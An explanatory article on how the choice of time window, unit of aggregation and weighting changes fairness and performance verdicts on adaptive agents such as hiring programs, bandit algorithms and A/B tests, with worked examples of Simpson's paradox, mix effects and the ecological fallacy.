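# How time windows and units of aggregation change verdicts on adaptive agents

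## What is measured: agent, metric, window and unit

An adaptive agent is a person, animal, program or AI system that changes its rule of conduct in response to what it observes. Examples include a recruiter who grows stricter as vacancies fill and a coding assistant that its maker retrains several times a day on what users accept. Regulators, auditors and engineers mostly judge such agents by rates, such as the share of applicants hired or the number of errors per thousand decisions. Somebody has to choose the period each rate covers and the unit it counts. If the agent's conduct stays the same, a longer period mostly makes the rate more precise. If its conduct changes, the same record can look acceptable when measured by month but unacceptable when measured by year, or the reverse.

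### Agents and policies

An adaptive agent changes its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper on programs that learn from reward, defines a policy as a mapping from the agent's picture of its situation to the probabilities of its possible actions. For a program that screens job applications, the situation is an application, the actions are "advance" and "reject", and the policy might be to advance anyone who scores above 70. The paper distinguishes the policy from the learning rule, which takes the agent's history and returns a policy. If the program raises its cut-off to 85 because too many people got through, it has a new policy but the same learning rule.

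An adaptive agent can be described as never changing its rule, since its learning rule and policy together form a single fixed rule from histories to actions. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) allows for policies of this kind. The description is legitimate but of little use to an auditor, who has a list of applications and outcomes but seldom the whole history the program was responding to. In that list, the same application has a different chance of success in March than in April.

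*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Its smallest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three icy squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and because of the ice, the mouse ends up on the side it heads for only 75% of the time. Heading right therefore wins the cheese 70% of the time, and heading left 30%. If the cheese is moved so that it is on the left 90% of the time, a mouse that learns of the change will head left. But if an observer pools 100 trials from before the change with 100 from after it, the mouse will appear to head right half the time, as if it chose without regard to where the cheese was.

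A thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, but the thermostat and its designers, taken together, would. Kenton and colleagues likewise hold that, for most trained programs, the training process adapts but the frozen policy it produces does not. A vendor that ships a frozen screening model and replaces it every quarter based on the previous quarter's results therefore runs a fixed agent within each quarter and an adaptive one over the year.

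Some systems change almost constantly. Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe a continual learner as an agent that carries on an implicit search indefinitely. A commercial system that comes close is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Behdin and colleagues report that its developers need 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a model and gather the data for the next update. If every cycle ends in a new model, one day's data come from 12 to 16 policies, and a month's data from several hundred.

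### Metrics, windows and units

A behavioural metric is a number computed from a record of an agent's actions to judge its conduct. One example is Cursor Tab's acceptance rate, the share of its suggestions that users accept. The window is the stretch of time or number of decisions that the metric covers, such as a calendar month or the last 1,000 decisions.

The unit is whatever is counted once, such as a decision, a user, a run (one attempt at a task from start to finish), a site or a group. Suppose one user of a coding assistant rejects 900 suggestions while nine others accept all ten of theirs. The acceptance rate is 90 out of 990, or 9%, if the unit is the suggestion, but nine of the ten users accept everything they see. The 9% is a pooled rate, which divides all events by all opportunities, regardless of which user, month or site they came from.

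An agent may also control how many opportunities its performance is measured over. Behdin and colleagues report that Cursor Tab's continual learning cut the number of suggestions shown by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. If the number of requests held steady, accepted suggestions per request rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Programmers may well be better off seeing fewer suggestions, but the 28% increase is in the share of suggestions accepted, not in the number of useful completions.

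Two metrics from hiring, the selection rate and the impact ratio, recur in the literature on fairness. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) defines the selection rate as the proportion of applicants whom an employer hires, promotes or otherwise selects. NYC DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), with which New York City's consumer and worker protection department regulates automated hiring tools, gives an example in which 100 Hispanic women apply and 40 get an interview, so their selection rate is 40%. The same rule defines the impact ratio as one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If white men in the same pool had a rate of 50%, the women's impact ratio would be 0.8. The US rule of thumb, set out in guidelines that the EEOC (2024) keeps in the federal code, is that a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.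 These guidelines may not last, because the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that they are unlawful. The federal personnel office, OPM, has since struck references to them from its own regulations, and according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review.

Groups are also units of aggregation, and an auditor can change the result by dividing them more finely. In one of NYC DCWP's worked examples, a tool screens about 2,570 applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 0.979 by sex and 0.84 by race and ethnicity. When the auditor combines the two categories, only Native American women fall below 0.8, with a ratio of 0.789. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule also lets an auditor leave out any category that makes up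 less than 2% of the data. These women make up 0.7%, so the auditor can omit the only ratio below 0.8.

### A program that treats everyone alike

Suppose a screening program selects half of all applicants in its first month and a tenth in its second, perhaps because most of the posts have been filled. In each month it treats groups A and B exactly alike. Group A has 80 applicants in the first month and 20 in the second, while group B has 20 and then 80.

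| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 40 of 80 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Month 2 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Both months | 42 of 100 (42%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 0.43 |

In each month, applicants from group B had at least as good a chance as applicants from group A, yet the pooled ratio is barely half the 0.8 threshold. The gap comes entirely from timing, because most of group A applied in the generous month and most of group B in the strict one. This is a mix effect, which is closely related to Simpson's paradox, where a comparison that holds in every part of the data reverses or vanishes in the total.

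The result depends on both the program's change of policy and the uneven arrival of the two groups. If the program had kept selecting half of all applicants, each group would have ended with 50 selected out of 100, however unevenly the groups arrived. The groups' pooled rates would also have matched if equal numbers from each had arrived every month. Pooling both groups together gives 60 selected out of 200, or 30%, a rate the program never applied to anyone.

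The 0.43 reflects a real difference in outcomes, since group B got 18 places and group A got 42. If the employer had advertised to group B only after the good month was over, group B would have a real complaint, but it would be about who heard about the jobs and when. The monthly ratios would still correctly describe how the program treated the people who applied.

### Hiding and manufacturing a breach

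A choice of window or unit hides a breach when it leads evaluators to miss that an agent broke a standard stated beforehand. It manufactures a breach when it leads them to conclude that the agent broke a standard it actually met. If the employer's standard was an impact ratio of at least 0.8 within each month, pooling the two months manufactures a breach. If the standard was 0.8 over the whole hiring round, the breach is real and the monthly ratios hide it. The figures are the same in both cases, so if a standard doesn't specify its window and unit, whoever calculates the result can decide what counts as a breach after seeing the record.

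Pooling can also hide discrimination within each month. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply each month for two months. The program selects 50 from group A and 20 from group B in the first month, then 20 from A and 50 from B in the second. The group with fewer selections has an impact ratio of 0.4 each month. Over both months, the program selects 70 of 200 applicants from each group, so the ratio is 1.0.

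Alamdari and colleagues illustrate this with two schedules for delivering 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries. The cheaper schedule gives country A 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B the same in the third and fourth. The other gives each country 10,000 doses a month throughout. Each country receives 40,000 doses under both schedules, but halfway through the cheaper one, country B has received none. Someone who assesses the schedules only at the end, which the paper calls long-term fairness, cannot tell them apart. The paper's alternatives are periodic assessment at fixed intervals, anytime assessment at every step, and bounded assessment, triggered by an event such as the delivery of each further million doses.

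Long cumulative windows hide recent misconduct because one new outcome can move an average over *t* outcomes by at most 1/*t*, as Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) prove in *Algorithmic Fairness*. If an agent with 10,000 clean decisions starts to break a rule in every decision, its lifetime violation rate will not pass 5% until the 527th violation. The rate over its last 100 decisions will pass 5% after six.

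Rules often specify only some of the agent, metric, window and unit. NYC DCWP forbids using a hiring tool whose last bias audit is more than a year old, but sets no period for the data in the audit. In one of its examples, an employer may rely on three years of its own records. The agency also lets auditors combine records from several employers. Two auditors could therefore both comply and calculate different impact ratios for the same tool.

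### What a longer record adds

With a fixed agent, more data is a straightforward good. Cano and colleagues model an agent's decisions as tosses of a coin, where the coin's bias (its probability of heads) stands for the chance that the agent accepts an applicant. An observer sees the tosses and not the bias. If the bias never changes, the observed share of heads after *t* tosses lies within

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2*t* )

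of the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence that is a margin of about 0.14 after 100 tosses and 0.014 after 10,000. A hundred times the record gives a tenth of the error, and the figure closes in on a fact about the coin.

Now suppose a process switches rarely between two coins, with biases of 0.9 and 0.1, and heads and tails come out even over the long run. An observer who applies the fixed-coin formula to 1,000 tosses of the first coin will put the bias between about 0.86 and 0.94, and would, in the paper's words, "unduly, yet confidently, declare the limit to be biased." If the process then switches and the observer adds 1,000 tosses of the second coin, the formula gives 0.5 with a margin of 0.03 for all 2,000 tosses, which describes a fair coin even though neither coin is fair.

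Cano and colleagues distinguish the average of the outcomes, the average of the biases behind them, and the bias of the current coin. These quantities are much the same for a fixed agent but can differ for an adaptive one. An applicant who wants to know whether past applicants got equal results needs the average outcome. A manager deciding whether to switch the program off today needs the current bias, and a long record can be a poor guide to it. The same distinctions apply to comparisons between groups, because Cano and colleagues treat each group's acceptance probability as a separate coin, whose bias may shift when, for example, a bank retrains its lending model on the loans it has already made.

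For a process that switches at random between coins the observer cannot identify, the paper gives a corrected margin for the long-run average. It is wider than the fixed-coin margin by a factor of three times the square root of the mixing time, which is roughly the number of tosses before the starting state has little effect on the process. With a mixing time of 100 tosses, the observer needs 900 times as much data as for a fixed coin to get the same precision, and must already know a bound on the mixing time. Without any assumptions about how the agent changes, the observer cannot estimate the long-run average, because a coin that lands tails until some distant toss and heads ever after looks, up to that toss, exactly like one that always lands tails.

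Statisticians commonly advise collecting more data when numbers are too small to be reliable. In such cases the EEOC allows evidence from "a longer period of time", or from the same procedure in similar circumstances elsewhere. Using a longer period is sound for a written test that stays the same from year to year. But if a vendor retrains a program every month, the longer period includes decisions made under other policies, and the extra data give a more precise estimate only of the average across all of them.

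### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence show how much the choice of window and unit matters, and they support different conclusions. Arithmetic and theorems establish what can or must happen to any record that meets their assumptions, but not how often real records meet them. Statistical theory and simulation provide error rates. In a simulation, researchers know the agent's true policy at every step and can count how often a test is wrong, though only for the kind of agent they chose to simulate. Court and regulatory records show which windows and units judges and agencies have accepted when money or liability depended on the choice, but the disputes that reach a court are not representative of all disputes. In an experiment, researchers can let an agent learn under controlled conditions and score the same behaviour over several windows, which is the best way to link a change of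 verdict to its cause. Observers of deployed systems have very large samples and study decisions with real stakes, but they usually lack access to the policy, so they often have to infer from the record when the agent changed.

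## Why a total can contradict its parts

A pooled rate is an average of the rates in the windows it covers, weighted by each window's share of the cases. If a program selects 50% of group A's applicants in one month and 10% in the next, its pooled rate for group A can be anything between 10% and 50%, depending on how many applied in each month. Group B has its own monthly rates and weights. If the two groups' weights differ enough, group A can have the higher rate in every month and the lower rate overall.

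### Simpson's paradox

Suppose the program selects a₁ of m₁ applicants from group A in the first month and a₂ of m₂ in the second, and b₁ of n₁ and then b₂ of n₂ from group B. The strict form of Simpson's paradox is the case where

a₁/m₁ > b₁/n₁ and a₂/m₂ > b₂/n₂, but (a₁ + a₂)/(m₁ + m₂) < (b₁ + b₂)/(n₁ + n₂).

In 1899 and 1903, the statisticians Karl Pearson and Udny Yule described associations that appear or disappear when groups are pooled. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, the computer scientist Pearl (2013) credits Cohen and Nagel with the first example of an association that reverses under pooling, in 1934, and Colin Blyth with the word "paradox", in 1972. The paradox is named after Edward Simpson, who published a short paper on it in 1951.

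The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) reproduces Simpson's figures for 52 patients. Half of the 40 treated patients recovered, and so did half of the 12 untreated ones. Among men, though, 8 of 13 recovered with treatment (62%) and 4 of 7 without (57%). Among women, 12 of 27 recovered with treatment (44%) and 2 of 5 without (40%). The higher recovery rate among treated men and women disappears in the total because men, who recovered more often than women with or without treatment, made up a third of the treated group but more than half of the untreated one.

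In a variant named after Yule, the groups do equally well in every part and differ only in the total. The two-month hiring example is a case of this, with an impact ratio of 1.0 in each month and 0.43 when the months are pooled.

The most famous case comes from the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973 its graduate departments admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell examined the figures by department in a 1975 article in *Science*. These are the six largest departments:

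| Department | Men: applicants | Men: admitted | Women: applicants | Women: admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Half of these men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which each admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Men did better in C and E, although people often retell the case as a complete reversal. The claim that every department admitted a higher share of women appears, for example, in a 2009 Microsoft talk on web experiments. Across all 85 departments, Bickel and colleagues found four with a statistically significant bias against women and six with a statistically significant bias against men. After correcting for department, they found a small but significant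 bias in favour of women.

The parts can also be time periods. The baseball player David Justice had a higher batting average (hits divided by times at bat) than Derek Jeter in both 1995 and 1996, yet Jeter had the higher average over the two years combined.

| | 1995 | 1996 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeter | 12 of 48 (.250) | 183 of 582 (.314) | 195 of 630 (.310) |
| Justice | 104 of 411 (.253) | 45 of 140 (.321) | 149 of 551 (.270) |

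Both men hit better in 1996, when Jeter had 92% of his at-bats for the two years and Justice had 25% of his. A club choosing between them on either season's average would have preferred Justice, though his lead was small enough to be luck. Jeter's 40-point lead in the two-year average comes almost entirely from how each man's at-bats were split between the seasons.

### Splitting a pooled gap

A short derivation separates the two influences. Let uₜ be the share of group A's cases that fall in window t and xₜ be A's rate there, and let vₜ and yₜ be the same quantities for group B. A's pooled rate is Σuₜxₜ and B's is Σvₜyₜ. For any four numbers,

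ux − vy = ½(u + v)(x − y) + (u − v)·½(x + y),

as multiplying out the right-hand side confirms. Adding up over all windows gives

pooled gap = Σ ½(uₜ + vₜ)(xₜ − yₜ) + Σ (uₜ − vₜ)·½(xₜ + yₜ).

The first sum is the within-window part, which multiplies each difference in rates by the average of the two groups' weights. The second is the mix effect, which multiplies each difference in weights by the average of the two groups' rates. In the two-month example, the two groups have the same rate as each other in each month, so the within-window part is 0. The mix effect is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 + (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.1 = 0.24, which is the whole gap between 42% and 18%.

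Now let the program treat group B worse in both months, and let most of group B apply in the generous one.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 28 of 80 (35%) | 0.70, against B |
| Month 2 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 0.50, against B |
| Both months | 18 of 100 (18%) | 29 of 100 (29%) | 0.62, against A |

The average weight is 0.5 in each month, so the within-month part of the A-minus-B gap is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = +0.10. The mix effect is −0.6 × 0.425 + 0.6 × 0.075 = −0.21. They add up to the pooled gap of −0.11. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to the total would find adverse impact against A, even though A has the higher selection rate in each month.

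In the Berkeley table, the admission rate for men is about 14 percentage points higher than for women. The same calculation splits this gap into a mix effect of nearly 18 points in favour of men, which comes from the departments each group applied to, and a within-department effect of 3.5 points in favour of women.

The sizes of the within part and the mix effect depend on which group's weights and rates are used. Von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, used formulas that take one group as the baseline. Their direct effect, which corresponds to the within part, multiplies the differences in rates by the baseline group's weights. Their indirect effect, which corresponds to the mix effect, multiplies the differences in weights by the baseline group's rates. With group B as the baseline, the reversal example has a within part of +0.13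 and a mix effect of −0.18, which leaves −0.06 of the gap unassigned. Averaging the two groups' weights and rates divides that remainder equally between the two parts, so the within part becomes +0.10. With group A's weights it would be +0.07. All three within parts are positive because A leads in both months. If A led in one month and trailed in the other, the choice of weights could change the sign.

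The mix effect is zero when both groups have the same weights or when the average rate is the same in every window, so the two-month gap required both uneven arrivals and a change of policy. A reversal also requires the groups' ranges of rates to overlap. If a program always selected between 40% and 50% of group A and between 20% and 30% of group B, no pattern of arrivals could put B ahead in the total. When the ranges overlap, some choice of group sizes will always produce a reversal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. A total can conceal more unfairness when an agent varies more between lenient and strict.

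The encyclopedia cites simulations in which reversals occur in no more than 3% of tables filled at random. That figure is a poor guide to records of adaptive agents, because the agents often change policy in response to the same events that change who is arriving. Even when both groups have the same mix of parts, the total can still misrepresent the parts for some metrics. In one published example, the odds ratio, which compares successes to failures in each group, has the same value in every part but half that value in the total.

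### Agents that set their own weights

In hiring, the weights depend on when people apply, but in many online systems the operator or the agent chooses them. A website tests a new page by showing it to a random share of visitors (the treatment) while the rest see the old one (the control). Engineers often start with a small share, in case the new page has a bug, and then increase it. Drawing on their work at Microsoft, Crook, Frasca, Kohavi and colleagues report in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (2009) that this gradual ramp-up makes it easy to pick the wrong winner. A Microsoft talk gives a simplified example with a million visitors a day, in which the conversion rate is the share of visitors who take the desired action.

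| | Friday (99% control, 1% treatment) | Saturday (50% each) | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) |
| Treatment | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The new page converts better on both days but worse overall, because 98% of the people who saw it came on Saturday, when conversion rates were lower for both pages. The within-day part of the difference favours the new page by about 0.2 percentage points, but the mix effect favours the old page by about 0.7.

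Here engineers changed the split, but a bandit algorithm changes it automatically, sending more visitors to whichever option has done best so far. Thompson sampling, a common version, shows each option with a probability equal to the current estimate of its chance of being the best. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketing test in which Thompson sampling was sending most traffic to message A after the eighth day. On day 14 a significance test found no clear difference between the messages, partly because so few people had seen message B. B had done better on most days, and A was ahead only in the running average, which pools all days.

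An outside auditor who pools the record carelessly gets a wrong figure but doesn't change the agent's behaviour. When a bandit makes the same mistake with its own record, it sends more traffic to the worse message, which makes the next pooled average more lopsided. Fiez and colleagues also found that success rates drifted in most of the marketing experiments with evenly split traffic that they examined, so the conditions for this error are common.

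*Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2020) simulates two million users visiting a fantasy football site over a week. Frequent users tend to arrive early and prefer a new page, while infrequent users arrive later and prefer the current one. An experimenter who shows the new page to 10% of users all week correctly keeps the current page, but one who raises the share to 50% halfway through and pools the results adopts the inferior new page. In 300 further simulations, a Thompson sampling bandit usually chose the wrong page, and in 267 of them it produced fewer conversions than a fixed split. This is a mix effect without a full Simpson's reversal, because neither page is better for both kinds of user.

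Designers can also build a choice of unit into an agent's training. In *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared a score computed over a whole dataset with the average of that score over single examples. The two agree if every example has the same denominator or the same score, but in general they differ, and a language program trained on the average can get worse on the total. The most extreme case they give is the Dice coefficient, which measures how well a program finds rare items. Averaged over single examples, it becomes plain accuracy. If one message in 100 is abusive, a filter that flags nothing scores 0 on the Dice coefficient for the whole dataset and about 99% on the average.

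### When to pool

Simpson noticed that sometimes the parts give the sensible answer and sometimes the total does. Lindley and Novick showed in 1981 that the same numbers can justify opposite decisions, depending on what they describe. Pearl argues that whether to use the parts or the total depends on what causes what.

In Simpson's medical example, sex affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers, and the treatment does not change anyone's sex. Sex is a confounder, and comparing men with men and women with women removes its influence. Suppose instead that the same table groups patients by blood pressure measured after treatment, and that the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. Comparing only patients with equal blood pressure would remove part of the drug's benefit. Blood pressure is a mediator, a step between cause and effect, so the total gives the right answer. The numbers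 are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which comparison is right.

Pearl's back-door criterion makes this exact for a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. To find the effect of X on Y, an analyst should divide the data by Z if Z is not an effect of X, and if Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. The effect then comes from averaging over the parts, with the same weights for every value of X:

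P(Y if X is set to x) = Σ P(Y | x, z) P(z).

Pearl also proves that if an action makes an outcome more likely in every subpopulation, and does not change the subpopulations' relative sizes, it must make the outcome more likely overall. Pearl thinks the paradox baffles people because they read the rates as effects, and effects cannot reverse when the relative sizes stay the same.

The criterion is only as reliable as the causal diagram it is applied to. Pearl imagines a study in which students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't, lower grades when the analyst compares students of the same age, and higher grades again when the analyst also divides them by parents' income. Each added factor can reverse the result, and without causal knowledge an analyst cannot tell when to stop adding them. An analyst cannot rely on the order of events either, because some factors that precede the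 treatment should be left out.

Several philosophers and statisticians reject parts of this account. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues point out that a reversal is just as surprising with marbles, where no causal question arises. The proportion of red marbles can be higher among big marbles than small ones in each of two bags, but lower once the bags are combined. In their survey, only 12% of students saw that the inequalities in the parts don't determine the direction of the inequality in the total. Fitelson, also without appealing to causes, thinks people are surprised because they confuse two readings of the claim that evidence raises a probability. These objections concern why people find the paradox strange, and leave Pearl's advice on what to do about it largely intact. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues themselves offer no general rule for what to do.

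Spanos's objection matters more to auditors in practice. Spanos argues that many textbook cases rest on badly specified statistical models, and that the frequencies in them do not reflect any underlying probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this standard would rule out real differences in effect between groups, but accepts that small samples can produce reversals by chance. In the reversal example above, group B's figure for the second month rests on one person out of 20.

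Pearl's rule also assumes that the analyst wants to know an effect. Someone who wants the two groups to end up with equal numbers of jobs can use the pooled figure whatever caused it. The diagrams are also poorly suited to agents that keep changing. Sprenger and Weinberger (2026), in *Notes to Simpson's Paradox*, observe that factors which change systematically over time call for a separate set of statistical methods. Blyth raised a related difficulty in 1972. The principle that an option better in every case is better overall seems not to apply when actions can depend, step by step, on events connected with the cases. An adaptive agent's actions depend on events in this way.

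### Applying the rule to an agent

Suppose the hiring program in the two-month example grew stricter because the posts were filling up, and group B applied later for reasons unrelated to the program. The month then affects an applicant's chances, but not because of how the program treats either group. An auditor who wants to know whether the program treated people alike should compare applicants within each month, and will find that it did. In the reversal example, the same comparison shows that the program treated group B worse, regardless of the total.

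Suppose instead that the program had learned to raise its cut-off whenever most applicants came from group B. The table of results would be identical, but the cut-off would now be a mediator, like the blood pressure in Pearl's example. Comparing applicants who faced the same cut-off would leave out the harm done to group B by raising it, and the mix effect of 0.24 would measure the discrimination. That discrimination would lie in the learning rule that chose each month's policy, even though the policy itself treated everyone alike.

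Both causes can also act together. Suppose filling posts would by itself have lowered the second month's selection rate to 30%, and the program's reaction to group B lowered it further to 10%. Without that reaction, the mix effect would have been 0.12, so the reaction would account for half of the 0.24.

An auditor cannot work out these shares from the table of selections. If the program's maker kept a record, it might be able to show what triggered the change. Otherwise the auditor could run copies of the program on batches of applicants, keeping the qualifications and the number of vacancies the same and varying only the proportion from group B, to see whether the cut-off moves.

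The right comparison in a bandit experiment depends on whether the messages or the bandit is being judged. To find out which message is better, the experimenter should compare them within days. To judge the bandit, which decides how to allocate traffic, a sound measure is the total number of conversions against what an even split would have produced. The Berkeley case also involves two separate questions. Comparing within departments is the way to find out whether admissions committees favoured men, but it does not settle whether the university had been fair in deciding how many places each department could offer. Weinberger, in *Simpson’s Paradox and Tests of Racial Discrimination*, likewise accepts that the paradox undermines uncritical use of benchmark tests for racial bias, and argues for using causal analysis to interpret them.

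Von Kügelgen and colleagues compared Covid-19 fatality rates in Italy and China. In early reports from the pandemic, a smaller share of confirmed cases died in Italy than in China in every age group, but a larger share died in Italy overall, because most Italian cases were people aged 60 or over. The researchers treated age as a mediator between country and death. The total effect is then the whole difference between the countries, and the direct effect is how the fatality rate would change if China's patients had faced Italy's fatality rates for their ages. The direct effect at first favoured Italy, but when the researchers tracked it through the spring of 2020, it changed sign in mid-March, about when health care reportedly collapsed in parts of Italy. Separating cases by age removed the effect of the different age mixes, but the result still depended on the date they stopped counting.

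### Standardisation and its limits

Standardisation removes a mix effect by applying each group's own rates to one common set of weights. If half of each group had applied in each month of the reversal example, and the program had kept its monthly rates for each group, it would have selected 30% of group A and 20% of group B. The impact ratio would then be 0.67, to the disadvantage of group B, which had the lower rate in both months. Weighting each of the six Berkeley departments by its share of all applicants gives admission rates of about 39% for men and 43% for women.

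*Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) describes a commercial test of a new algorithm for placing ads in a feed. The system that allocated ads gave the new algorithm too many members from a segment that seldom bought anything. The pooled comparison showed no significant difference (p = 0.154). After the analysts adjusted for segment by regression, which serves the same purpose as standardisation, the new algorithm had a lift of 1.84% (95% confidence interval 1.64% to 2.05%).

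The analyst still has to choose the common weights, and the choice can decide the verdict. Suppose a program selects 50% of group A and 45% of group B in a lenient month, then 10% and 5% in a strict one. With equal weights, the standardised rates are 30% and 25%, and the impact ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. If the strict month gets a weight of 80%, the rates are 18% and 13%, and the ratio falls to 0.72, which fails. A standard that relies on standardised rates therefore needs to fix the weights in advance.

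Every group also needs enough cases in every window. Nearly all of the women's standardised lead at Berkeley comes from department A, to which only 108 women applied. This requirement is harder to meet with agents that learn to avoid an option. Fiez and colleagues weight each day by its share of all traffic, so that a message that is truly better every day is also better in total. They estimate the result by dividing each success by the probability that the algorithm would show that message. As that probability shrinks, the estimate becomes very erratic. Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy (2019), in *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning*, give the example of an action that a system takes 1% of the time. The action has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 records, and a single appearance then counts for about as much as the other 99 records together. In a real advertising dataset of 21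 million records, they found that a single record had a weight of 49,000.

Dividing by probabilities also requires that they were recorded. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) confirms that such estimates stay unbiased when the policy changes over time, provided the recorded probabilities are accurate at every step. Ma and colleagues report that accurate logging is hard in practice, and that human operators sometimes override a system's decisions for reasons that are never logged.

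Adjustment removes only the influence of factors that the analyst knows about. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) reported that Bing users clicked the second ad on a page 7.5% of the time when the system had predicted many clicks for the top ad, and 6.2% of the time otherwise. The pattern reversed when the researchers divided the pages by the system's prediction for the second ad. Where that prediction was low, users clicked the second ad 4.8% of the time when the top ad's prediction was high and 5.1% otherwise. Where it was high, the rates were 15.6% and 18.1%. The researchers suspected that people who were searching for something to buy clicked more on every ad, and warned that another unknown factor could reverse the result again.

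When an agent changes its policy within a window, that window's total still contains a mix effect. Shorter windows reduce the effect but contain fewer cases. For a ramp-up with a few fixed stages, the Unofficial Google Data Science blog recommends a weighted average over the stages. For a bandit whose split can change with every visitor, the analyst needs to model how results vary continuously with time, which is much harder in practice, according to the blog.

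Standardised rates also describe a hypothetical record in which the mix was different but the agent behaved exactly as it did. That record could never have existed if the program would have set a different cut-off for a different mix of applicants. Even rates from randomised experiments can depend on the mix. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) describes a LinkedIn test in which the measured effect of a change shrank as the company extended it to more users.

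*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines tests in which two learning algorithms share the data they collect. In these tests, the algorithm that looks better side by side can be the worse one to deploy. As a check, the paper proposes giving the apparent winner more traffic and watching the overall average. If the average falls, the comparison between the two algorithms was probably wrong.

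## What group and period totals say about single cases

An auditor who has the individual records can compare a total with its parts. But often the auditor has only the totals, such as a maker's weekly summary, and wants to learn about the cases behind them.

### The ecological fallacy

Suppose an AI assistant answers 100 questions a week and sometimes searches the web first. Its unpublished records show that searching makes an answer less reliable, but its maker publishes weekly totals that could lead a reader to conclude the opposite. In the first week, the assistant searched for 40 answers and got 32 of the 100 wrong. In the second week, it searched for 60 and got 20 wrong.

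| | With search | Without search | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 20 of 40 wrong (50%) | 12 of 60 wrong (20%) | 32 of 100 wrong (32%) |
| Week 2 | 18 of 60 wrong (30%) | 2 of 40 wrong (5%) | 20 of 100 wrong (20%) |
| Both weeks | 38 of 100 wrong (38%) | 14 of 100 wrong (14%) | 52 of 200 wrong (26%) |

Perhaps the assistant searches when a question is hard, and between the two weeks its maker both improved the model and told it to search more often. The reader has committed the ecological fallacy, inferring how individual cases behave from figures for groups or periods. Researchers who average the learning curves of many animals risk the same error, because a smooth average curve can come from animals that each improve in one jump.

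Answers with a search are wrong more often both in each week and in the total, so this is not a case of Simpson's paradox. The reader's mistake was to draw a conclusion about answers from a comparison of weeks.

### Robinson's correlations

The standard demonstration is the sociologist Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Robinson used the 1930 US census, which covered 97 million people aged ten and over, to correlate illiteracy with race and with foreign birth, first across individuals and then across the percentages for whole areas. A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

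| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | 9 census divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 16% of Black people were illiterate, compared with 3% of white people, so the area figures for race have the right sign, but they greatly exaggerate the strength of the link. Nearly 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3% of the native-born, so the area figures for foreign birth have the wrong sign. This is because immigrants had mostly settled in regions where few native-born people were illiterate, and had largely avoided the South, where many were.

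Robinson listed well-known studies of crime, voting and birth rates that had used area correlations because individual ones were not available, and concluded that area correlations cannot substitute for individual ones. An inference about individuals from group data can still be true. Idrovo (2011) points out in *Three Criteria for Ecological Fallacy* that studies in Ukraine using grouped radiation doses had linked iodine-131 to thyroid cancer, and that a large study of individuals later confirmed the link.

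### Why grouping inflates or flips a correlation

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter on simulated maps, splits it into two sums. With N cases, of which nᵢ fall in group i,

covariance = (1/N) Σ nᵢ(x̄ᵢ − x̄)(ȳᵢ − ȳ) + (1/N) Σ nᵢ Covᵢ(x, y).

The first sum comes from differences between the groups' averages, and the second from the covariance within each group. Keeping only the group averages discards the second sum.

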